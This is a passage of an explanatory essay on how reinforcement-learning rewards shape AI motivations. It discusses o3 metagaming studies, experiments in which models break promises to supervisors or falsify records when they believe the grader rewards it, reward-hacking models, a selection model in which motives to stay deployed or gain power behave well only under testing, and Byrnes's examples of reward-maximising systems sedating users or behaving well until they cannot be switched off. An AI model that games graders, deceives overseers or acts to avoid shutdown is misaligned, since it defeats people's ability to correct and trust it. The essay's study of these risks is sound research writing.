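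This is a fair description of the claw, but it is less clearly right for a language model that has read about how AI companies train their models and can reason about how they will score its work.

### What o3 believed about its grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks one such model, o3, through part of its RL training, before any safety training. The company uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. On a set of safety tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming of all kinds also rose on tests of ability, and in at least one test it rose even though the model's reasoning did not get longer.

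In one test, the model reasoned more and more about what would earn reward, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. OpenAI found very little successful reward hacking during this stretch of training, and no sign of the villainous character that appears in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

To find out whether such a model acts on its beliefs about reward, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of o3 on thousands of fake memos, news articles and other documents in which OpenAI's *grader*, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents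 with the two preferences swapped. They did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised this as a test.

Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The researchers ran the experiment on two *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

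| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the right-hand condition, the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise even though the documents also taught it that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Such good behaviour lasts only as long as the model believes that honesty scores well. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify official records, the gap between the two conditions was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

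The researchers checked whether the late checkpoint had just become more responsive to fake documents in general. They wrote new fake documents about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, in which the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described conflicts among the other three. The trend towards the grader was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

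Training models to reward hack also seems to make them more sensitive to graders. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and to a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Reversing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the reward-hacking one. With another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

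These results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model trained by RL ignores where its reward comes from. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim that such a model will not mainly value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it cares about reward in itself or wants a high score to protect some other goal, and their method cannot distinguish these motives.

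The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, which seems to make a big difference. In the test about falsifying records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about scores. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The released o3 also had lower scores than the two checkpoints according to a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a 2026 follow-up.

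### Habits that outlive their reward

A 2026 essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude Opus tries too hard to appear successful, and it is easy to get the model to see that the user dislikes this but nearly impossible to get it to stop. A model flexibly pursuing the user's approval would change its behaviour. Claude Opus is more like the Brelands' raccoon, which kept rubbing its coins together even though this delayed its food.

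A critic replied that the experiments on o3 show models adapting to what they predict the grader will reward. The essay's author agrees about those experiments, but thinks that most of the trouble people have with models in everyday use comes from reflexes. The two positions are compatible, and Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not in others. A model could pursue a high score on coding tasks that resemble its training, but act only on reflexes when someone asks it for advice about a wedding speech.

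### Which motives survive training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) proposes a way to predict when each outcome will occur. In this model, a motivation is anything in an AI that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. Training strengthens a motivation to the extent that acting on it earns reward. The model predicts which motivations an AI will end up with from how well each would do in training and how likely it was to arise in the first place.

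Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 coding tasks and gives it a point for each solution that passes an automatic test. For 50 of the tasks, the test is faulty and rejects correct code. Once the model is capable enough to achieve its goal, its score depends on what that goal is.

| What the model is after | Points in training | What it does if offered a high reward for something harmful |
|---|---|---|
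| Code that works | 950 | Declines |
| Reward | 1,000 | Accepts |
| Remaining in use | 1,000 | Declines, so that the developers keep it |
| Power in the long run | 1,000 | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| Several things, depending on the task | 1,000 | Depends on the mixture |

The motivation the company wanted gets the lowest score. The other four score equally well, so the company cannot tell from the scores which of them the model has. The company could fix the faulty tests, if it can find them. It could also tell the model during training to pass the tests by any means, so that a model that follows instructions would also get full marks.

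A mixture of narrow motivations is more likely to be enough when training uses only a few kinds of reward. With more varied training, the model keeps meeting situations its habits don't cover, and a general motivation such as seeking reward does better. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a reward-seeker needs less reasoning to reach a decision than a model that has to work out how a high score will serve some distant goal. But many different distant goals could give a model a reason to seek a high score.

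Training doesn't always produce the motivations that would score highest, because a model can learn only from what it tries. If it attempts a certain cheat once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it will never try the cheat in 1,000 tasks, in which case training won't reinforce it. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is one reason current models still behave much as they did after pretraining. They expect pretraining's influence to shrink as developers use more RL.

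Developers also test models before release, for example by offering a reward for bad behaviour, as in the table's last column. This should expose a model that simply wants reward, but a model that wants to remain in use, or to gain power later, has a strong reason to behave well during the test. Testing could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave worse models, unless developers have other ways to tell such a model from one that means well.

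Mallen and Shlegeris do not assign probabilities to these outcomes, and they accept that the order of events in training may matter more than their model allows. For example, an AI that is caught cheating early may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have worked. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, identifies a more important omission, the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motives. The woman who refuses the drug is deliberating in this sense when she considers what the reward would turn her into and decides not to let it.

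## Is AI training more like evolution or like a lifetime of learning?

As Turner pointed out, natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Others draw a more worrying lesson than Turner did, which is that an AI system trained to do what people want may end up wanting something else. Both arguments treat evolution as the training and a human being as the trained model. But a brain also goes through something like training, starting around birth, and AI training can be compared to that process instead.

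| Role in AI training | Evolution comparison | Lifetime comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Designer who chooses the score | Nobody | Natural selection |
| Training algorithm | Natural selection | Learning in one brain |
| What training changes | Genes | Connections between neurons |
| Training signal | Surviving copies of the genes | Innate rewards, such as a sweet taste |
| Learned aim | What people want | What this person wants |

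Whether a woman's love of a certain bakery counts as a training failure depends on the comparison. In the evolution comparison it does, because training rewarded having descendants, and pastries do little to help with that. In the lifetime comparison, training rewarded sweetness, and she has learned very well where to find it. Any failure happened earlier, when sweetness became a stand-in for good food. For a developer, the evolution comparison illustrates the risk of goal misgeneralisation, while the lifetime comparison illustrates the risk of badly chosen rewards.

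### People who don't want descendants

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the evolution comparison its best-known form. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle but isn't trying to do anything, and plants similarly follow rules that natural selection has favoured. A human brain also searches among possible plans for ones that score well by its own standard, which is not the number of copies of its genes. When people do something new, such as deciding not to have children, they can do very badly by evolution's standard and well by their own.

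Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could likewise produce an AI system that searches for plans using a standard its developers never chose. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny, but also, to some extent, an existence proof.

People who repeat the argument usually cite contraception. They say evolution gave us a desire for sex, and technology then let us have sex without having babies. But people limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers have generally had smaller families than farmers. Most people also want to have children and look after them, apart from wanting sex. A couple who stop at two children may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors in different circumstances.

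Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) and counts humans as a triumph of alignment. Cannell estimates that our species has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species at copying its genes. Cannell adds that if intelligent species tended to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of others that died out this way.

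Critics replied that natural selection favours genes whose share of the population grows, even when the population as a whole does worse, rather than large populations as such. For instance, a bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and replace them. Once every bush has become a tree, the trees shade each other and may produce less fruit than the bushes did. By this standard, people who could raise five children but choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

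The human population grew for a very long time although hardly anyone cared about copies of genes. AI developers can learn from this that pursuing its own aims can long remain a good way for a learner to meet the standard that shaped it. But birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to keep their populations stable, so developers can also see that good results in the past did not guarantee that people would keep producing them once they had new options.

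### Two robots, two kitchens

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it aligned. People who expect it often point to how abruptly human abilities outgrew those of other animals.

Pope's objection starts from the difference in speed between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Selection changes the genome slightly once per generation. If a brain updates itself just twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years. Genes do not pass any of those changes on, so selection can adjust only how a brain starts out, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. It cannot correct a child's learning while it is going wrong. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the connections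 that produce the model's behaviour, and developers can stop training, inspect the model and change the reward.

This undercuts the story about contraception. The tea robot made its mistake with the red tin because it learned an aim in one kitchen and then acted on it in another. People alive today did not learn their values on the prehistoric savannah. A modern person is more like a second robot with the same reward function that did all its training in the new kitchen. If the two robots have different aims, this shows that different training produces different aims, but not how well one robot's aims will hold up when it moves.

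Pope attributes the human leap in ability to culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. He expects no comparable leap in AI, because developers have no similar store of wasted learning to draw on. This account is disputable, since many animals also pass on what they learn, for example through teaching or imitation, and nobody knows exactly why only human culture advanced so rapidly.

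Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI. He compares it to a car company run by lunatics who used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing from the explosions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that if humans had turned out to be devoted to spreading their genes, everyone would have taken it as good news about AI. He argues that the opposite finding must therefore be at least slightly bad news.

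Mowshowitz is right about this, but "slightly" may be the important word. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that trained AI systems usually do, or usually do not, acquire unintended aims. If they usually do, this person would have expected people to be indifferent to their genes with 95% probability. If they usually do not, the figure would have been 80%, because Pope's two levels of learning would cause such indifference anyway. Learning that people are indifferent then raises the probability that AI systems usually acquire unintended aims from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

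Mowshowitz is also not reassured by the idea that modern people are a new training run. If aims depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods should expect those systems to have new aims.

Evolution is therefore reasonable evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a learner that wants another. But we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in AI training, or how far what the learner wants will be from what it was selected for. The comparison would be closer if developers built systems that kept learning on their own after release. Developers would then supply the starting point and the rewards, but most of the learning would happen outside their direct control, just as genes supply a brain's starting point and rewards but don't directly control most of what it learns.

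### Where does a brain keep the idea of death?

If Pope is right, the lifetime comparison is the one to study, and the first question is how much of a person's values the genes can specify. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree during training. But before training, the developer can't know which connections will represent that concept, and so can't write a program that rewards the system for thinking of trees.

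Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes are subject to the same limit. The idea of death probably doesn't form in the same neurons in everyone, so a gene couldn't specify which neurons to connect to fear. Even if concepts usually form in roughly the same places relative to each other, that wouldn't explain why people blind from birth care about others. Their brains are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it.

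Genes can, however, use signals that always arrive at the same place. The genome determines the position of the nerve cells that carry information from the eye, so an innate circuit could respond to a simple face-like pattern and trigger a reward. Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%, and concludes that complicated human values must grow out of experience and fairly simple circuits like this one. If so, AI developers might be able to do something similar.

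In a comment on the essay, Cannell counters with the example of newly hatched chicks. A crude innate circuit draws a chick to any large thing moving nearby, which is nearly always its mother. The chick learns what she looks like and later follows only her. If a person or a hang-glider is there first, the chick may follow that instead. Cannell says the genes have in effect located a learned concept through a rough proxy. Turner answers that the process begins with something the chick sees, so it fits the essay's argument. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what "direct access" means.

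Jan Kulveit raised a harder objection in the same discussion. He argued that bodies had systems for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before brains had a cortex, and that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what those older systems will do. Merely thinking about a menacing stranger with a weapon can therefore trigger the older systems' response to danger. Turner agreed that the essay should have said more about this, but asked for evidence that genes can influence reactions to abstract ideas in this way.

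The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a different objection to the argument in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Differences in people's values are partly genetic, and genes explain more of the differences in behaviour as people get older. If genes only set up a few simple rewards and people learned the rest from experience, Miller would expect genetic influence to fade with age.

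Byrnes replied that the influence of genes on values could just as well grow with age. Suppose Alice was born with rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but never heard any during her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and ideas, and is more likely to find the ones that suit her. So twin studies can show that genes affect values, but they can't distinguish genes that specify a value from genes that make it pleasant to learn.

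Byrnes also points out that humans have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between neurons. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. These numbers rule out a separate genetic instruction for every neighbour, river and brand of chocolate that somebody likes. They don't settle how much is innate, because a short program can produce a long and intricate output.

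The lifetime comparison thus gives some support to the hope that simple rewards can lead to values too complicated to write down, since something like this seems to happen in every child. It doesn't show that a machine will get the same values from different rewards and a different upbringing. It also has no good counterpart for pretraining, because a newborn hasn't learned from any text.

### Rewards that nobody designed

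In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which creatures had to find food and avoid obstacles and carnivores. Each creature inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated how well it was doing. The world provided no rewards, but the creature could improve its action network by learning, using the evaluation network's output as the reward. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and only selection over many generations could change it.

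Most of the early creatures had terrible judges. If a creature's judge treated carnivores as good, learning made the creature better at running straight towards them. Even a good learning rule was harmful in these creatures until the reward was roughly right. Learning became useful as selection removed the bad judges over the generations.

An exact measure of success may still be a poor reward to train on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined a measure of fitness, tried many reward functions on learning agents, and looked for the one whose agents ended up fittest. In one task, food and water were in different places and an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness depended only on how much of the time the agent was not hungry. Agents ended up fitter when the reward function also took account of thirst than when the reward was fitness alone.

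An agent with unlimited time and foresight would learn that water makes eating possible, and would need no separate reward for drinking. But the agents in the experiment had short lives and a lot to learn. Limited foresight also lowers the value an agent places on drinking. If the food is six steps from the water and the discount factor γ is 0.5, a drink that leads to a meal worth 1 is worth only 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. A direct reward for relieving thirst makes up for this low value.

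Animals face a more extreme version of this problem. Many invertebrates die before their young hatch, so they could never learn from the number of offspring they had. An innate attraction to suitable mates works much better. So what people want differs from what evolution selected for partly because a limited learner does better with a different reward function, and not simply because something went wrong.

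But extra rewards suit the conditions that shaped them. An agent rewarded for relieving thirst will keep returning to water even in a world where thirst no longer stops it from eating, just as people keep seeking out sweet food now that it is plentiful. Developers who reward a model for useful intermediate steps take the same risk, and they have far fewer generations in which to find out what goes wrong.

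### Many drives or one

Miller thinks developers should study how genes keep brains aligned. Genes are slow and unintelligent, yet they build brains that are far more capable than genes and still mostly serve to copy them. People may soon be in a similar position with their machines.

Miller thinks evolution almost never relied on a single general goal. Animals have separate drives for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and other needs, and a hungry gazelle that notices a lion is more afraid than hungry. These drives also had to resist manipulation. For example, chicks that beg harder than their siblings get more food, and parents have evolved some resistance to begging. Miller therefore suggests dividing alignment into separate problems, each with its own solution. Defending a system against cyberattacks might work like an immune system, sharing electricity and computing power with people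 might resemble food-sharing in primates, and a household robot that minds children might need something like the instincts of animals that help raise others' young.

He warns, though, that evolution got here through a vast number of failures, most of them fatal, which we can't risk. Byrnes doubts that we can learn much from the failures, since evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too. He also points out that an animal with many drives still has to do one thing at a time. Someone choosing between television and the gym has to weigh hunger, tiredness and company against each other, so a mind with separate drives still needs some way to combine them.

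*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives a more formal reason for keeping some goals apart. It questions three assumptions of RL: that a fixed mathematical description of the environment is the right place to start, that learning means searching for the best policy, and that a single number can express any goal. It argues that evolution produces many designs that work well enough to survive, but no best one. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and it makes no sense to ask which is the better design.

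An example illustrates their argument about the single number. Suppose a day's foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, and the animal can tolerate an average risk of 1% a day. It should forage on about half of all days. Now suppose a single reward counts the food and subtracts x units for each percentage point of risk, so that a day's foraging is worth 10 − 2x. If x is below 5, the animal should forage every day, and if x is above 5, it should never forage. If x is exactly 5, all schedules score the same, including foraging every day, so no value of x makes foraging on half of all days uniquely best.

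A developer can avoid this by giving the learner a separate limit on risk, which engineers already know how to do. So the example is a good argument against combining every safety requirement into one score, but not against learning from reward.

### When the copies compete

AI systems may also literally evolve. Developers and customers copy some models widely and abandon others, so the traits that get a model copied become more common. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when such selection would favour systems that help people.

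In their model, each copy of an AI system either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into making more copies. People try to reward the helpful ones. They reward a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish copy with probability 1 − s, and the reward is worth a fraction B of a copy's normal resources. Selection favours helping all the time if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

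The left side is the extra reward a copy can expect for being helpful, and it must at least equal the cost. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper.

Suppose helping uses 10% of a copy's resources and the reward is worth 20%. The table shows the resources each kind of copy has left for making more copies in normal times, on a scale where a selfish copy that gets no reward has 1.

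| How often people identify copies correctly | Helpful copy | Selfish copy | Share of helpful actions that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 100% |
| 70% | 1.04 | 1.06 | about 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0% |

In the middle row, the drawbacks of helping outweigh its direct benefits, but helping survives as a kind of insurance. Copies of a model share weights and equipment, so one failure can hit all of them, and people are more likely to restore the helpful ones. The 33% figure is based on the assumptions that such a failure occurs in 2% of training-and-release cycles and that the systems can't recover without people. If they could restore themselves even 13% as well as people restore them, selection would favour systems that don't help at all.

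The insurance works only if copies choose independently, but copies of one model often act alike. Identifying the helpful systems also takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit when others do. A further problem for value alignment is that "helpful" here describes only what a system does, so a system that served people purely because service got it copied would count as helpful. The formula can be used to predict when such a system would stop serving them.

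*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a conflict between finishing a task and following a rule. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does that, the whole line dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. In the long run, the line grows fastest when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time.

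An agent can also learn these proportions from experience, which Brennan and colleagues call socialisation when people supply the rewards. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 experiences rewarded following the rule, so it breaks the rule 10% of the time. If developers then reward only the task, the agent will break the rule half the time after 800 more experiences. With ten times as much early experience, this would take 8,000. But the first agent's violation rate doubles to 20% after only 125, while it still follows the rule most of the time. An agent that remembered only its latest 1,000 experiences would retain none of its early ones after 1,000 rounds of task-only training.

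## Could human social instincts be built into a reward function?

The agents in Brennan and colleagues' model follow a rule because people reward them for it, and they drift away from it once people reward something else. But a person may return a lost wallet even when nobody is there to praise or pay them, perhaps because it feels good to imagine the owner's relief. If the human brain supplies such rewards by itself, a developer might be able to build something similar into an AI system. One prominent recent plan for rewarding future AI systems instead relies on instrument measurements and user reports.

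### Heart rate, sleep and steps

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human examples. They object to the usual way of rewarding a language model, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, because that person will never reward a good idea that looks bad to them. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what actually happened. For example, to improve a cake recipe, they would ask someone who had eaten the cake.

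In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton list dozens of possible reward signals, from profits and exam results to hunger and energy use. No single signal would suit every user, so they suggest that a neural network choose and combine signals to fit what a user asks for. If someone types "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback gradually changes which signals the system pursues and how it combines them.

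Silver and Sutton think a flexible reward could make AI safer in one respect. A system with a fixed reward for making paperclips might carry on until it had used up the Earth's resources, but a flexible reward could change long before then in response to signs of human concern. They compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it. They don't claim that a flexible reward guarantees alignment, and they accept that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act alone for long periods.

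### A step counter on a paint shaker

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable system could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death, attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or drugging the user to make them sleep longer.

Suppose the reward is one point per thousand steps plus one point per hour of sleep. A healthy day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16 points. A step counter attached to a paint shaker might record 60,000 steps, which earns 68 points with the same sleep. When the user complains, the feedback cuts the weight on steps to a tenth of its original value. The healthy day now earns 8.8 points and the paint shaker day earns 14, but the system can earn 20 by sedating the user for 20 hours.

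A designer could reward the system directly for the user's satisfaction, but the system would still have to measure that satisfaction through something like a button press or a tone of voice, and it could force or manipulate the user into supplying that signal. Byrnes imagines a reward built from 100 signals, each with an adjustable weight. If every setting of the weights would lead a powerful system to do something terrible, Byrnes argues, a clever way of choosing the weights does not help.

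Byrnes agrees that correcting rewards by trial and error works well today. Developers train a system, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Silver and Sutton's scheme would automate part of this process. Byrnes expects the method to fail once a system can plan around the correction, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. A reward for fitness over the next hour would give the system much less reason to make such plans, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

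The paint shaker example assumes a system that pursues the measured reward itself, and Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that every system would. A system that had only ever earned points when its user went for walks might come to value the walks themselves. Byrnes considers the possibility that flaws in the reward and flaws in what the system learns from it could cancel out, but sees no reason to expect this. His objection is strong as a reply to a published safety plan, because the plan contains nothing that would make the system care about the user.

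### A few paragraphs in three hundred pages

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that researchers have neglected how to design reward functions. He guesses that a typical 300-page RL textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can completely change what a system learns. For example, AlphaZero would become extremely good at losing board games if it got −1 for winning and +1 for losing.

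He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work on AI, most of whom study how the brain learns from reward rather than how it decides what is rewarding. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive the learning.

Some research has addressed how to design reward functions. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is optimal, and Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for rewards that help a limited learner. But both groups started with a goal that was already defined, and nobody has a definition of kindness that a program could use. Even honesty is hard to reward. Byrnes points out that penalizing lying sounds like a good idea, but it amounts to penalizing getting caught lying, which sounds like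 a bad one, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects.

### A part that learns and a part that rewards

Human brains sometimes make honesty and kindness rewarding, and Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a learning part and what Byrnes calls a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, begins life knowing very little and builds up a person's understanding of the world. The steering part supplies the innate drives, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

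The steering part does some sensory processing of its own. One brainstem area, the superior colliculus, responds quickly to movement, faces and threats without help from the visual cortex. But it has no concept of a friend who has just lost his job. That concept forms somewhere in the cortex during a person's life, and genes can't specify where, so the theory has to explain how an innate circuit could respond to it.

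Byrnes proposes that the brain links the two parts by training many small predictors. For example, when a spider scuttles past, an innate circuit makes the heart race. A predictor learns which cortical activity tends to come just before that reaction, and can later trigger it when somebody merely mentions a nearby spider. The predictor thus turns a learned idea into one of the few signals that the steering part can use.

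*Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, explains why these predictors should affect reward. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, people would learn to close their eyes. Because the thought of the spider is also unpleasant, they have a reason to deal with it. Similarly, a mother can be upset about a son who is ill in another country without seeing or hearing him.

### When Anna looks at Ben

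Suppose Anna notices her friend Ben across the room. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits that respond to faces, voices and ways of walking set off a signal that another person is present. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles into whatever state best fits her other thoughts, which are about Ben. If Ben is grimacing, that part of her cortex briefly represents pain.

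A predictor that learned from Anna's own pain now responds to Ben's. Because the signal for another person is active at the same moment, the steering part can treat the pain as his. How much it matters to her depends on two more quantities, which are whether she sees Ben as a friend or an enemy, and how much seems to be at stake when she deals with him. Leaving out a lot of detail, the reward is roughly

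reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose Anna's friendliness towards Ben is +1, his importance is 2, and his pain counts as −3. Her reward is the product of these numbers, −6, so she has a reason to help him. If he were an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, the reward would be +6 and she would enjoy his suffering.

Byrnes calls the reward for a friend's pleasure *Sympathy Reward*. It can produce compassion or the opposite. Suppose Anna's reward is −6 while she watches Ben in pain. If she ends his pain with 2 points' worth of effort, her reward rises to −2, but if she looks at her phone instead, it rises to 0. She might also persuade herself that he is fine or that he deserves the pain, or stop seeing him as fully human. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to another person's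 suffering.

Byrnes's explanation includes a second reward from the same circuit, which he calls *Approval Reward*. The circuit should react most strongly when somebody looks Anna in the eye or says hello to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So her brain often rewards Ben being pleased with *her*. Over time Anna learns to imagine what people she respects would think of her, even when they aren't there. This grows into pride and a wish to follow their norms, so she returns the wallet because she likes being an honest person.

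The theory could also explain why some people care far more about admiration than about others' welfare. A circuit that reacts only to strong signals such as eye contact will mostly reward a person for being liked, while one that also reacts to weaker signals such as a stranger's voice in the distance will reward them more often for other people's happiness.

Approval also restrains sympathy. Someone who cared only about other people's pleasure might slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Most people would be ashamed to do that.

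### Helpful rats and missing cells

Experiments support some of the background to this theory. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 paper which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if detailed instructions had evolved there and the cortex had evolved to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when mice are reunited. These results are good evidence for innate social circuits, but they don't show that any animal finds another's happiness rewarding.

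In one experiment, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, they released a trapped rat, but only if they were friendly towards it. Byrnes cites both experiments but admits that neither result needs his theory to explain it. A rat might help another simply because it likes the sound of contented squeaks.

In songbirds, social context can change a learner's reward. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine system responds to errors in its song, but when it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress those error signals. This makes it more plausible that a brain could compute something as complicated as Approval Reward, though matching a song to a memory is a different task from guessing what another person feels.

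Everything specific about Anna and Ben is conjecture. Nobody has found the signal for another person or the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Byrnes describes the division into two parts as "rock-solid in my mind", but says that the social circuits he proposes are speculative and "oversimplified at best". He suggests that experimenters find the cells that respond to faces and trace where they connect. His theory seems to predict that thrill-seekers and others with weak arousal would care more about status relative to compassion, but he says he has not checked this. The theory's fit with everyday life is weaker evidence for it, because he developed it partly to explain everyday life.

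### Teddy bears, lies and forced bliss

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if developers gave human-like social rewards to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned like a brain. By default, he expects a brain-like AGI to pursue its goals with no concern for people. He would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out human traits such as teenage angst and bloodlust. He would also fix the friendliness setting above zero so that the system would never enjoy anyone's suffering.

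Byrnes worries first about whom the system would care for. Human circuits reliably make people care about their families but not about bacteria. People differ about flies and bees, and may change their minds after reading an essay or because their friends have. An AGI with slightly different detectors might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or spend a fortune on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards tuning it to care about people and letting animals benefit from people's concern for them, which would leave animals such as pigs roughly as well off as they are now.

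Good conduct might also depend on nobody having too much power. Suppose a lie would gain someone 1 point of reward, but getting caught would lose them 100 points through shame. With a 2% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 2 points, so they do better by being honest. A system clever enough to cut the chance to 0.1% would expect to lose only 0.1 points, so it would lie. A system rewarded for being admired could go further and brainwash people into admiring it.

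Byrnes argues both sides of this in a long dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist points out that people's behavior tends to deteriorate when they have unchecked power or no company. The optimist notices that Byrnes hates the idea of getting caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. Pride in being honest and correct can explain both, while fear of disapproval can't. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. His account of his own motives is weak evidence for that, especially since he has never had anything like that much power.

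The remaining worry is that a goal about outcomes will override virtues. Sympathy Reward by itself favours making everyone feel as much pleasure as possible, even if that means strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the system proud to respect people's wishes. The result therefore depends on how strong each reward is.

Suppose a system gets s points of reward for each unit of pleasure another person feels. Helping a friend adds 5 units of pleasure but subtracts 1 point for effort, so the system helps if s is above 0.2. Forcing bliss on someone adds 100 units but subtracts 50 points of pride, so the system does this if s is above 0.5. Any setting between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a system that helps people and respects their refusals. Byrnes's optimist argues that a workable range like this should exist.

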